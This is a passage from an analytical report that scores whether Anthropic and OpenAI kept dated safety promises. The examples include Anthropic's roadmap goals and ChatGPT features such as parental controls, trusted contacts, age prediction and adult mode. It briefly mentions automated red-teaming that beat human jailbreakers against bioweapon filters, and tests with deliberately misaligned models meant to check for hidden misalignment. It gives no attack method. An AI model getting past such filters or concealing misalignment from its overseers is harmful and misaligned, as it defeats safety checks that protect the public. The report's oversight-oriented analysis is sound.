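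Anthropic wrote in the roadmap that it hoped and expected to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule", so it's fair to judge the dates as predictions as well as a way to create pressure. Without such a statement, a date meant to create pressure may not be an honest forecast. For example, a manager who needs a report in June might ask for it in May.

Some of the dates also seem to reflect when Anthropic thought it would need the work. The company considered it plausible that its AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have achieved most of the goals by then. Seven of the eight original targets fall on or before 1 January 2027. A date chosen for this reason is not evidence that staff can finish the work in time. Leike set the milestones for Superalignment in a similar way, by working backwards from its end date.

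Anthropic can change the goals, but it says it will try not to make them less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It could still change them for better reasons, such as deciding that other work matters more. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a team has moved to more important work or fallen behind.

### The goals so far

Eight dated promises under the roadmap had an outcome by 5 December 2026. These eight came from five of the original goals, because the first security goal led to two projects with their own dates and the data-retention goal included a follow-up decision. The remaining goals are due on 15 December 2026 or later. The "date set" is the date given in Anthropic's archive, which for the February goals is five days before they became public.

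| Promise | Date set (2026) | First target | Stated confidence | Revisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch one to three security research projects | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write a report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Finished on 29 March |
| Set a follow-up goal on data retention or announce that there won't be one | 19 February | Six weeks after the report (10 May 2026) | None | None | Announced on 5 May that there won't be one |
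| Secure-environment study, Phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May 2026 | None | Moved to 30 September on 5 May | "Broadly achieved" on 30 September, without physical security |
| Prototype for verifying a model's outputs | 2 April | 30 September 2026 | None | None before completion | Finished on 30 September, then renamed |
| Publish policy proposals | 19 February | 1 July 2026 | None | None | Published by 10 June |
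| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 19 February | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Rule on public updates reworded on 10 July | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Automate red-teaming | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

### Easy first steps

The two goals due on 1 April were preparation for harder work. The security goal required Anthropic to choose and begin one to three "moonshot" projects and set further dates for each. These were ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic listed seven candidates, including a pilot for continuously vetting staff in high-risk roles. It chose one of these, a mock secure research environment, and added an unlisted project, a way to verify which model produced an output.

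Anthropic announced the launch on 2 April, the day after the target, and its archive lists the goal only as met "by April 2nd". The company has usually logged a goal some days after completing it, so the launch counts as on time, and it was at most a day late.

The data-retention report concerned customers whose data Anthropic agrees not to keep. Such agreements protect sensitive information but make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the internal report on 29 March, three days early. It then had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one, and either would have met the deadline. On 5 May, five days before the six weeks ran out, it announced that it wasn't setting a new goal.

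Anthropic said it was already working on a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish it. This may well be true, but outsiders have no date against which to check the larger project.

Small first steps can still be good planning, because a team that spends a few weeks looking into a project before setting a deadline should be able to set a better one. Anthropic set two such deadlines on 2 April. It met one exactly and missed the other by four and a half months.

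### The secure-environment study

Anthropic wanted to know what its everyday research would look like under extreme security, and how much productivity it would lose. It planned to simulate, at very small scale, networks cut off from the outside world, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. On 2 April it set 15 May as the date for Phase 1, which consisted of an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

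On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. The company said it had decided to move the relevant staff and resources to another roadmap goal, a broad improvement of its security due in July 2027, because this would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

The page then showed two different dates for about twelve weeks. The roadmap version dated 5 May gives 15 September as the new target, while the log on the same page gives 30 September (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said this was a typing error, and it looks like one, because the company corrected it on 29 July, well before either date.

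On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal, and its archive gives 30 September as the completion date. It had made the inventory and begun implementing the listed controls. It had also built prototype environments and run work in them to measure lost productivity. It had not focused on the matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work".

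The overrun ratio runs from the first announcement of the date:

overrun ratio = (2 April to 30 September) ÷ (2 April to 15 May) = 181 ÷ 43 ≈ 4.2

This is about twice the ratio for xAI's three-month plan, partly because the study's original schedule was short. The study was 138 days late, compared with about 100 days for xAI's plan. Measured against the revised date, the study would have a ratio of 1, meaning no delay.

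In Anthropic's favour, the study finished within six months of its launch, and Anthropic had said in February that each security project should answer its main questions in that time. The 15 May date was for an early phase. Anthropic also did more than Phase 1 required, which was an inventory and a cost analysis, with no building. The study still counts as late, and it counts as reduced in scope because the project Anthropic described on 2 April included physical security and the October entry doesn't mention the promised analysis of timelines.

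Anthropic's reason for the delay may be good. If the broader security work was more urgent, keeping the original date would have been a mistake. That date would still have been a poor prediction, because planners taking the inside view leave out risks such as managers needing the same people elsewhere. In April Anthropic had warned that it might give the project lower priority, but only once it had seen the results of Phase 1.

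The study also seems to have changed Anthropic's plans. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible soon, but in October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future".

### Verifying which model produced an output

The other security project addressed the risk of attackers secretly altering one of Anthropic's models after training. Anthropic promised a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and the prototype would "sign" each output so that anyone checking it could trace it to a specific set of weights.

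Anthropic reported that it met this goal on the day it was due. It had built a prototype that runs on its live systems and checks that outputs come from particular weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models read and write. A digital signature shows whether anyone changed a message after it was signed. The signing had already caught one rare, harmless fault.

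Anthropic then renamed the project "inference verification", because its aim was high confidence in the outputs and "provable inference" suggested too narrow a method. The difference could matter because the original goal included the word "provably", and a mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer is stronger evidence than most other checks.

Anthropic also presented a proof system, FlashProve, on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It uses a zkSNARK, a cryptographic proof that lets someone verify a computation without repeating it. Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving every answer on a live system would therefore take a great deal of computation, so FlashProve is probably separate from the prototype that Anthropic reported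 in October.

The prototype counts as on time and complete because its stated purpose was to link outputs to weights, and Anthropic says it does. Someone who insisted on the word "provably" could reasonably disagree.

### Policy proposals that the log makes look late

The policy goal was to publish ambitious proposals for managing the risks of AI worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic first mentioned the proposals in its log on 8 July, when it wrote that its Advanced AI Framework met the goal. Anyone relying on the log would conclude that they were a week late.

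Anthropic published them on 10 June, 21 days before the target, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* covered the publication. The framework from Anthropic (2026) is dated June 2026. Four weeks after publication, Anthropic recorded the goal as met.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments should be able to block the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and to fine developers in proportion to their worldwide revenue. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, hire independent evaluators and protect their systems from theft. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research.

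The goal was to manage risks globally, but Anthropic wrote these substantial proposals "primarily with the US federal government in mind". The company says many of the principles apply elsewhere and encourages other governments to adapt them. That is enough to count the goal as met, though a framework designed for several countries would have matched the original wording better.

### The Constitution goal

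Claude's Constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. By 1 October Anthropic aimed to have more systematic ways of checking that it trained its models accordingly. The goal had several parts:

- keep the public Constitution in line with the version used in training
- check a representative sample of training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the Constitution
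- assess models' behaviour, using interpretability research (the study of a model's internal computations) as well as ordinary tests
- thoroughly test whether its arguments for a model's alignment hold up, probably by building deliberately misaligned models and seeing whether the assessment catches them

Anthropic changed the first part in July. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. The 90 days now begin when it deploys a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can allow a much longer delay. For example, if Anthropic rewrote the Constitution internally on 1 March and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 June, the public version would be due on 30 May under the old wording and 30 August under the new one.

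On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal and reported on each part. It had kept the public Constitution up to date. Its automated assessment now measured how well each model followed the Constitution, and all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability.

Anthropic had done some tests with deliberately misaligned models and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended". The company relies on these tests to judge its models. In its August Risk Report, it gave its experience with deliberately harmful training processes as one of four reasons for thinking that its models were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment.

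Anthropic also stopped routinely checking its training data. It had run the check on a representative sample and found nothing its existing reviews had missed. A later run on another sample again flagged nothing.

Dropping a redundant check can be sensible, but a check that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have caught a real problem. The goal covered conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so the check might have missed subtler ones. Anthropic could measure this by planting harmful examples in the data and counting how many the check catches, much as Leike proposed testing AI critics with deliberately flawed answers. Anthropic's log entry includes no such figure.

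The Constitution goal counts as reduced in scope. Anthropic did most of the work, but it did less testing than planned and reduced the data check to an occasional one. It gave no new date for either. It said it wanted to think more about which goals are most effective for alignment, and it kept only the 90-day rule for public updates as a minimum.

### Red-teaming finished 87 days early

Anthropic already paid hundreds of outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method of red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) that was at least as good as all of those participants together at getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It was moderately confident of meeting this goal, because it had a technical approach in mind but considered this "a research problem" whose progress was hard to predict.

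It finished on 6 October 2026. The test used eight questions from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, each tried against three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters. In the 24 resulting comparisons, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

The result is strong, but the 24 comparisons are not independent, because they cover only eight questions and a technique that works on a question for one generation of filter may also work on the next. Comparing the system with the best human submission also ignores variety, since hundreds of people might find many different weaknesses where an automated system finds the same one repeatedly. Anthropic did judge the system's findings more substantial overall, which was the test it set in February, and it plans to publish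 the details. The log entry describes tests only on biological filters, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

This is the roadmap's clearest counterexample to the planning fallacy. It was a research problem with an uncertain outcome, and Anthropic solved it in 72% of the time it had allowed.

### Two ways to count

A strict count treats a goal as met only if Anthropic delivered its full scope in substance by the first date it announced. A lenient count uses revised dates and accepts Anthropic's own judgement of whether it achieved the goal. The ratios for the February goals measure time from 24 February, when the roadmap became public. The one exception is the ratio for the follow-up decision, which measures time from the completion of the report.

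| Promise | Timing | Overrun ratio | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security projects launched | On time | 1.00 | Met | Met |
| Data-retention report | 3 days early | 0.92 | Met | Met |
| Data-retention decision | 5 days early | 0.88 | Met | Met |
| Secure-environment study | 138 days late | 4.21 | Missed | Met |
| Output-verification prototype | On time | 1.00 | Met | Met |
| Policy proposals | 21 days early | 0.83 | Met | Met |
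| Constitution | Retired 18 days after the target | – | Missed | Missed |
| Automated red-teaming | 87 days early | 0.72 | Met | Met |

Anthropic met six of the eight promises on the strict count and seven on the lenient one. The Constitution goal is unmet on both counts because Anthropic classifies it as retired rather than completed.

Three of the successes were easy first steps. Of the other five goals, Anthropic met three on the strict count and four on the lenient one. Someone who took "provably", "globally" and "chemical" literally could reject the prototype, the policy proposals and the red-teaming as incomplete, which would reduce the strict count to the three easy steps. That would be too harsh, since Anthropic delivered most of what each of those goals was for.

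### Anthropic grades its own work

Williams and Freund were concerned that Anthropic judges its own progress, and noted that it also decides what to redact. They still thought the roadmap valuable, because concrete near-term goals make it easier to assess whether the company's plans are realistic. Mowshowitz was more sceptical, finding most of the roadmap very high-level, though with some good details. He read the new policy as a plan that Anthropic could change at any time, and whose value therefore depends on how much one trusts the company.

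Outsiders can fully check only two of the eight outcomes: the policy proposals and the public announcement about data retention. They can check parts of the Constitution goal by reading the Constitution and the system cards. For the rest, they have only Anthropic's description. The company redacts the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. The redactions are reasonable for security work, but they make it hard to judge how much of a goal the company has achieved.

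The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees receive the unredacted roadmap, so people inside the company could contradict a false claim of success. Honest mistakes are harder to rule out. For example, when Anthropic assessed the risk from its models in February 2026, it did not account for the contractors whose conversations its bioweapon filters were not screening.

Anthropic has graded itself fairly candidly. It volunteered that it had skipped the physical security work and done less testing than it intended, and it kept the goals' old wordings, which make a strict count possible. Only the date for the policy proposals can be checked against a news report, and in that case Anthropic's log made its performance look worse than it was.

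The policy also requires each Risk Report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals that Anthropic missed. The August report covered the period to 15 July, so the next one should cover the retirement of the Constitution goal. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That review could establish whether Anthropic reported on its goals as promised, but it doesn't assess the quality of the safety work.

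### Did confidence predict success?

Anthropic was highly confident that it would launch the security projects and deliver the data-retention report, and it did both. It was only moderately confident that it would finish the red-teaming method, which it completed almost three months early.

Anthropic's confidence matched its results less closely for the Constitution goal. It had high confidence in the parts of the assessment that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did. It delivered the interpretability work, but the testing of its alignment arguments fell short, even though most of that testing seems to belong with the high-confidence parts. It had moderate confidence in the data check, which it later stopped running routinely.

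These results are too few to show whether Anthropic's confidence was well judged. If "highly confident" means a 90% chance of success, a forecaster who succeeded 90% of the time would meet two out of two such goals 81% of the time, but one who succeeded only half the time would still do so 25% of the time. Confidence expressed in words is also harder to compare with results than the percentages that Buehler and colleagues used to show that their students were overconfident. Anthropic gave no confidence level for the secure-environment study, the goal with the longest delay.

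## OpenAI's promised safeguards for ChatGPT users and creators

Anthropic gave almost every goal on its roadmap its own date, but OpenAI was vaguer when it announced 120 days of work on protecting ChatGPT's users. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, it set a firm deadline only for parental controls on teenagers' accounts, which it promised "within the next month". It said it would "soon" start passing some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. It hoped to launch as many of its other planned improvements as possible by the end of the year.

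OpenAI had described those improvements a week earlier in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which it wrote after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It planned to:

- recognise more kinds of crisis, such as a person who hasn't slept for two nights and believes they are invincible
- offer one-click access to emergency services, and perhaps a network of licensed therapists
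- help users reach people they trust
- strengthen protections for teenagers, including through parental controls

The 120-day period ended on 31 December 2025. A promise to launch "as many as possible" is hard to break, because the company can always say that it could not have launched more. The year-end date was therefore a goal rather than a commitment for most of the plan.

### Parental controls

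OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September, 27 days after announcing them and three days before its one-month deadline. The overrun ratio is 27 ÷ 30, or 0.90.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes controls available once a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The teen's account then automatically reduces graphic content, sexual or violent role play and similar material. The parent can also switch off ChatGPT's memory, voice mode and image generation, or set hours when the teen can't use it. When OpenAI's systems detect that the teen may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case and alerts the parent if there are signs of acute distress.

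OpenAI delivered nearly everything it had promised. The settings it listed at launch did not include the promised option for parents to disable chat history, but they did include several it had not promised. The controls count as on time and complete. OpenAI had a head start because it had begun building features for families earlier in 2025, and the ratio covers only the last month of that work.

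The controls protect only teenagers who accept the invitation. A teen can unlink the accounts later, but the parent then gets a notification. OpenAI also warned that users could get around the safeguards if they tried.

### Sensitive conversations and trusted contacts

In August, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast models and reasoning models. To fix the weakness, OpenAI planned to have the router send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked.

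The router already existed, so the hard part was detecting distress reliably. OpenAI said only that routing would come "soon," so the promise can't be scored on timeliness, regardless of when routing began.

Trusted contacts took much longer than parental controls. OpenAI began rolling the feature out on 7 May 2026, 247 days after it announced the plan and 127 days after the 120-day window closed. The overrun ratio is about 2.1 (247 ÷ 120), similar to that of xAI's three-month plan.

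According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the feature works as follows:

1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If OpenAI's systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
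3. Trained staff review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason for concern but no details of the chat.

Technical difficulty explains only part of this delay. OpenAI had used the same process of automatic detection, human review and notification to alert parents since September 2025. Extending it to adult users raised new questions about consent and privacy, and staff presumably had many more conversations to review. OpenAI gave no reason for the timing when it launched the feature.

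The original date may also have meant little, since OpenAI perhaps set it before anyone had designed the trusted contacts feature. In August 2025 OpenAI was only "exploring" ways to connect users with people close to them and "considering" having ChatGPT contact someone on a user's behalf. A week later it listed trusted contacts under a 120-day plan. This report counts the feature as late, but notes that OpenAI missed a goal and did not break a commitment.

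OpenAI delivered at least some of the other safeguards it had promised. By May 2026 it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and calms conversations. Its summary of safeguards that month doesn't mention one-click access to emergency services or a network of therapists. OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that the network would "take time and careful work to get right".

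### Age prediction

Parental controls help only teenagers whose parents set them up. To reach the others, OpenAI was developing a system to estimate whether a user is under 18 and, if so, apply the teen settings automatically. The system would also apply them when the estimate was uncertain.

OpenAI announced its age-prediction system separately from the 120-day plan. On 29 September 2025 it said it was building the system "over the coming months". It began the rollout 113 days later, on 20 January 2026, as Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. The EU rollout was to follow within weeks. This timing fits "the coming months", but that phrase is too vague to calculate an overrun ratio.

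In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT that uses age prediction and is meant for every user the company can detect is under 18. It uses no romantic language and does not suggest that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). At the time, OpenAI faced a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

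Seven weeks later, the child safety group Common Sense Media reported that the teen version's safeguards weren't working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). It found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These are one organisation's tests, but the group doesn't criticise OpenAI automatically. It had advised the company on the parental controls, and one of its directors had called them "a good starting point".

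### Adult mode: a product that waited

OpenAI also needed age checks for a product it wanted to sell to adults. On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer more mature content in December, including "erotica for verified adults". OpenAI would introduce stronger age checks to keep this content from children. The date of the announcement comes from *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026).

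In December an OpenAI executive moved the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode to the first quarter of 2026. In March, with the quarter almost over, the company postponed it again without setting a new date. A spokesperson said OpenAI was concentrating on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal (Engadget, *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*), and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*).

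Later that month OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely and gave a different reason. It wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several other problems:

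- OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to reverse this safely. When they trained on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.
- Advisers warned that users could form unhealthy attachments, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission.
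- Some investors thought it put the company's reputation at risk for little profit.

The age checks were not accurate enough either. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10% in internal tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At a 12% error rate, about 12 million minors a week could have had access to erotica.

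The same system could still be useful for protecting teenagers. If it mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the teen gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT, as they would have without age prediction. Once the ordinary version for adults includes erotica, the same mistake does new harm by giving the teen access to it. OpenAI could reduce such mistakes by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but that would shut out more of the adults it was building the product for. The system it delivered was therefore accurate enough for adding protections for teenagers, but not for controlling access to erotica.

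In March, OpenAI first explained the delay mainly as a matter of priorities. Within weeks, it was citing research that could take years. These reasons are compatible, since a company can have more urgent work and also worry about users' mental health, but someone relying on the first explanation would have expected a much shorter delay.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reported on 6 September that adult mode still had no launch date. The feature was then 249 days late. Altman had allowed at most 78 days, from 14 October to the end of December, so the overrun ratio was at least 4.2. His post also linked the December date to the stronger age checks. If the date applied to them as well, age prediction was 20 days late when its rollout began.

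Adult mode was delayed longer than trusted contacts, but its delay was much less dangerous. People in distress went on using ChatGPT without trusted contacts, whereas the delay to adult mode meant that no child could obtain erotica through a wrong guess about their age. That delay hurt OpenAI and adults who wanted the product. Counting days late would make the two delays look like the same kind of failure, even though a developer should hold back a product like adult mode when a safeguard isn't ready.

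Giving up adult mode is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a more valuable product. Investors saw a "relatively small upside" in adult mode, so OpenAI had little to lose by dropping it. OpenAI did not hold back GPT-5.3-Codex over the disputed misalignment safeguards.

### Media Manager

OpenAI's longest-overdue promise in this group was to writers, artists and other creators. In *Our approach to data and AI* (7 May 2024), the company announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators specify which works they owned and whether OpenAI could train its models on those works. It aimed to have the tool "in place by 2025".

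That could mean before 2025 began or during the year. OpenAI resolved most of the ambiguity four weeks later in a letter to the US Copyright Office, *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), which gives the planned launch as "early 2025".

Website owners could already block OpenAI's data-collecting software through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages such programs may visit. But many creators don't control the sites where their work appears. A photographer may post a picture on a personal site, and other people may then copy it to a hundred other sites. Media Manager would recognise the picture wherever it appeared, without relying on an ownership label in the file, which someone could remove. It would do the same for text, sound and video.

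Building the opt-out system was a hard problem, and OpenAI said it would take "cutting-edge machine learning research". An intellectual property lawyer quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* pointed out that even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify copyrighted material. OpenAI would also have needed to check that people owned the works they claimed.

There is little sign that OpenAI tried very hard to build Media Manager. In August 2024 a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the tool was "still in development". When the deadline arrived, a former employee told TechCrunch: "To be honest, I don't remember anyone working on it." BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025), citing TechCrunch, adds that a person outside OpenAI who coordinates work with the company had discussed the tool with it but received no updates,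 and that a member of the legal team who was involved had become a part-time consultant. BGR cautions that one former employee might not have known about the project, but nothing OpenAI has released since contradicts that account. Like the computing power promised to the Superalignment programme, Media Manager seems to have lost out to other priorities.

OpenAI has not replaced Media Manager with anything equivalent. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using an official form on which they state which opt-out methods they honour. In *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026), OpenAI described robots.txt, which it had called incomplete when it announced Media Manager. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page offers a form for complaints about its compliance with copyright rules, but filing a complaint does not exclude a work from training.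 OpenAI had earlier let photographers opt out of training for its image generator, but they had to submit and describe every picture separately.

If "early 2025" means the end of March, Media Manager was 520 days late by the date of that summary, with an overrun ratio of at least 2.6. OpenAI has probably abandoned the tool, though it never announced this.

### Specific dates, lawsuits and difficulty

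| Promise | First date given | Delivery | Overrun ratio | Outside pressure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | Within a month of 2 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 0.90 | Lawsuits over harm to users, state attorneys general | Detecting distress and reviewing alerts |
| Routing | "Soon" | Not scored | – | Lawsuits over harm to users | Detecting distress |
| Trusted contacts | 2025 if possible | 7 May 2026 | 2.1 | Lawsuits over harm to users | Consent, privacy and human review |
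| Age prediction | "The coming months" | From 20 January 2026 | – | Lawsuits over harm to users | Telling teenagers from adults |
| Adult mode | December 2025 | None by 6 September 2026 | At least 4.2 | Advisers and investors opposed to launch | Age checks and filtering illegal content |
| Media Manager | Early 2025 | None by 2 September 2026 | At least 2.6 | Copyright lawsuits, EU law | Recognising works in any medium |

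OpenAI met its most precise deadline, for parental controls, but missed the dates it gave for adult mode and Media Manager. The precision of a deadline may partly reflect how close the work already was to completion. OpenAI had been building family features for months when it promised parental controls, whereas Altman chose December for adult mode before the company had rolled out the age checks that adult mode depended on.

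Lawsuits seem to have mattered more. Panzer notes seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025, and by March 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI faced at least eight alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life, alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. This pressure may help explain why OpenAI released parental controls, age prediction and trusted contacts, but it applied to all three, so it doesn't fully explain why they took 27, 113 and 247 days respectively.

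OpenAI was also under legal pressure to deliver Media Manager. Newspapers and other copyright owners had sued the company, and an AI policy specialist quoted in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) thought it was building the tool to comply with EU law. But delivering the tool would have helped OpenAI less, because an opt-out from future training would not settle claims about past training, and OpenAI could meet its EU obligations with simpler methods.

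A good opt-out tool could also have deprived OpenAI of valuable data. In February 2025, around the time Media Manager was due, the company argued against an opt-out system in its reply to a British government consultation, published in *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). It warned that if owners could easily reserve their rights, most copyrighted data might become unavailable for training. It also said that no machine-readable standard for opting out individual works functioned at scale, and that labels embedded in files were unreliable. Those are real obstacles, but OpenAI had designed Media Manager to recognise works without such labels.

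Engineers had worked on adult mode and run into specific problems, so difficulty probably helps explain why it stalled. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for Media Manager if hardly anyone was working on the tool. But it may have mattered earlier, by making it easy to put off an expensive research project with little commercial benefit.

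## How often the plans slipped, and why

The six cases contain 39 promises with a date or a trigger and enough evidence to score. Developers kept 14 of them in full by the first date they gave. The table sorts all 39 by the kind of work promised and lists each once, so a promise that was both late and reduced in scope counts as late. In the two disputed cases, the company denies that anything was due.

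| Type of promise | Promises | Kept in full | Reduced in scope only | Late or undelivered | Abandoned | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks promised at Seoul | 13 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other documents | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Product features | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineering projects | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Research programmes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Resource pledges | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
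| Conditional safeguards and tests | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 2 |

Several of these entries depend on a judgement. The Seoul row leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had frameworks when they signed. It also leaves out the four companies that joined three days before the deadline. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), one of those four, Magic, had published its policy in July 2024, seven months before it made the promise. xAI's framework and its missed three-month plan count as one promise. The engineering projects are security goals from Anthropic's roadmap, while the roadmap's red-teaming and Constitution goals are counted as research, along with Superalignment. The table omits ChatGPT's adult mode because it was a product whose release depended on a safeguard. It also omits promises due "soon", because their due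 dates can't be determined.

### How much the scoring matters

On the strict count, which uses the first date and settles disputed cases against the developer, 14 of the 39 promises (36%) were late. On the lenient count, eight (21%) were late. The six promises that were late only on the strict count were the two disputed cases, the secure-environment study, trusted contacts, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and xAI's limit on dishonesty.

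The gap is much wider for promises kept. By the strict count, developers kept 14 (36%), but they could argue that 27 (69%) were either kept or not yet due. Most of the disagreement about whether AI companies keep their promises therefore seems to be about what they promised, and much less about when they delivered it.

Moving a single promise changes either share by 2.6 percentage points. Some larger changes are also defensible.

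| Change to the table | Late, strict scoring | Kept in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 39 (36%) | 14 of 39 (36%) |
| Leave out the Seoul frameworks | 9 of 26 (35%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Leave out Anthropic's roadmap | 13 of 31 (42%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |
| Count the three frameworks that predate Seoul as kept | 14 of 42 (33%) | 17 of 42 (40%) |
| Count Media Manager and the four missing Seoul frameworks as abandoned | 9 of 39 (23%) | 14 of 39 (36%) |
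| Add three more model releases | 16 of 42 (38%) | 15 of 42 (36%) |

One could reasonably leave out the roadmap because, as thezvi points out, its entries are "public goals" and not commitments. Leaving it out lowers the share of promises kept by ten points, more than any other change here. The three extra releases are Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Deep Research. Gemini 3.1 Pro had its model card on time. GPT-4.1 had no safety report because OpenAI said the model didn't need one. Deep Research's system card came weeks late, as Fortune (2025) reported.

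Published tallies differ for similar reasons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories (40%) failed to keep their promise to publish a framework. The eight are probably the six companies with no framework plus IBM and Samsung, whose documents were too narrow to qualify. The twenty include some that had finished the work before they promised it and two that had three days to do it.

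### Late, reduced or abandoned

Of the 25 promises that developers did not keep on the strict count, 14 were late, eight were only reduced in scope and three were abandoned. Developers eventually delivered on six of the 14 late promises, after delays of three days to about six months. For the other eight, there is no record that the promised work ever arrived for the company or model concerned.

Whether a plan counts as late or abandoned depends partly on whether the company announces dropping it, so a developer that quietly lets a promise lapse gets the milder code. Nobody announced the end of Media Manager, so it counts as late. Anthropic's pause commitment counts as abandoned because the company explained the decision in its changelog.

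Documents were late or thin, but no company openly withdrew any of the 22 in the table. Companies withdrew only promises about research and conditional safeguards, which would have taken far more resources to keep than a promise to write a document. A company short of time can also shorten a document, and five of the Seoul signatories published something narrower than the commitments described.

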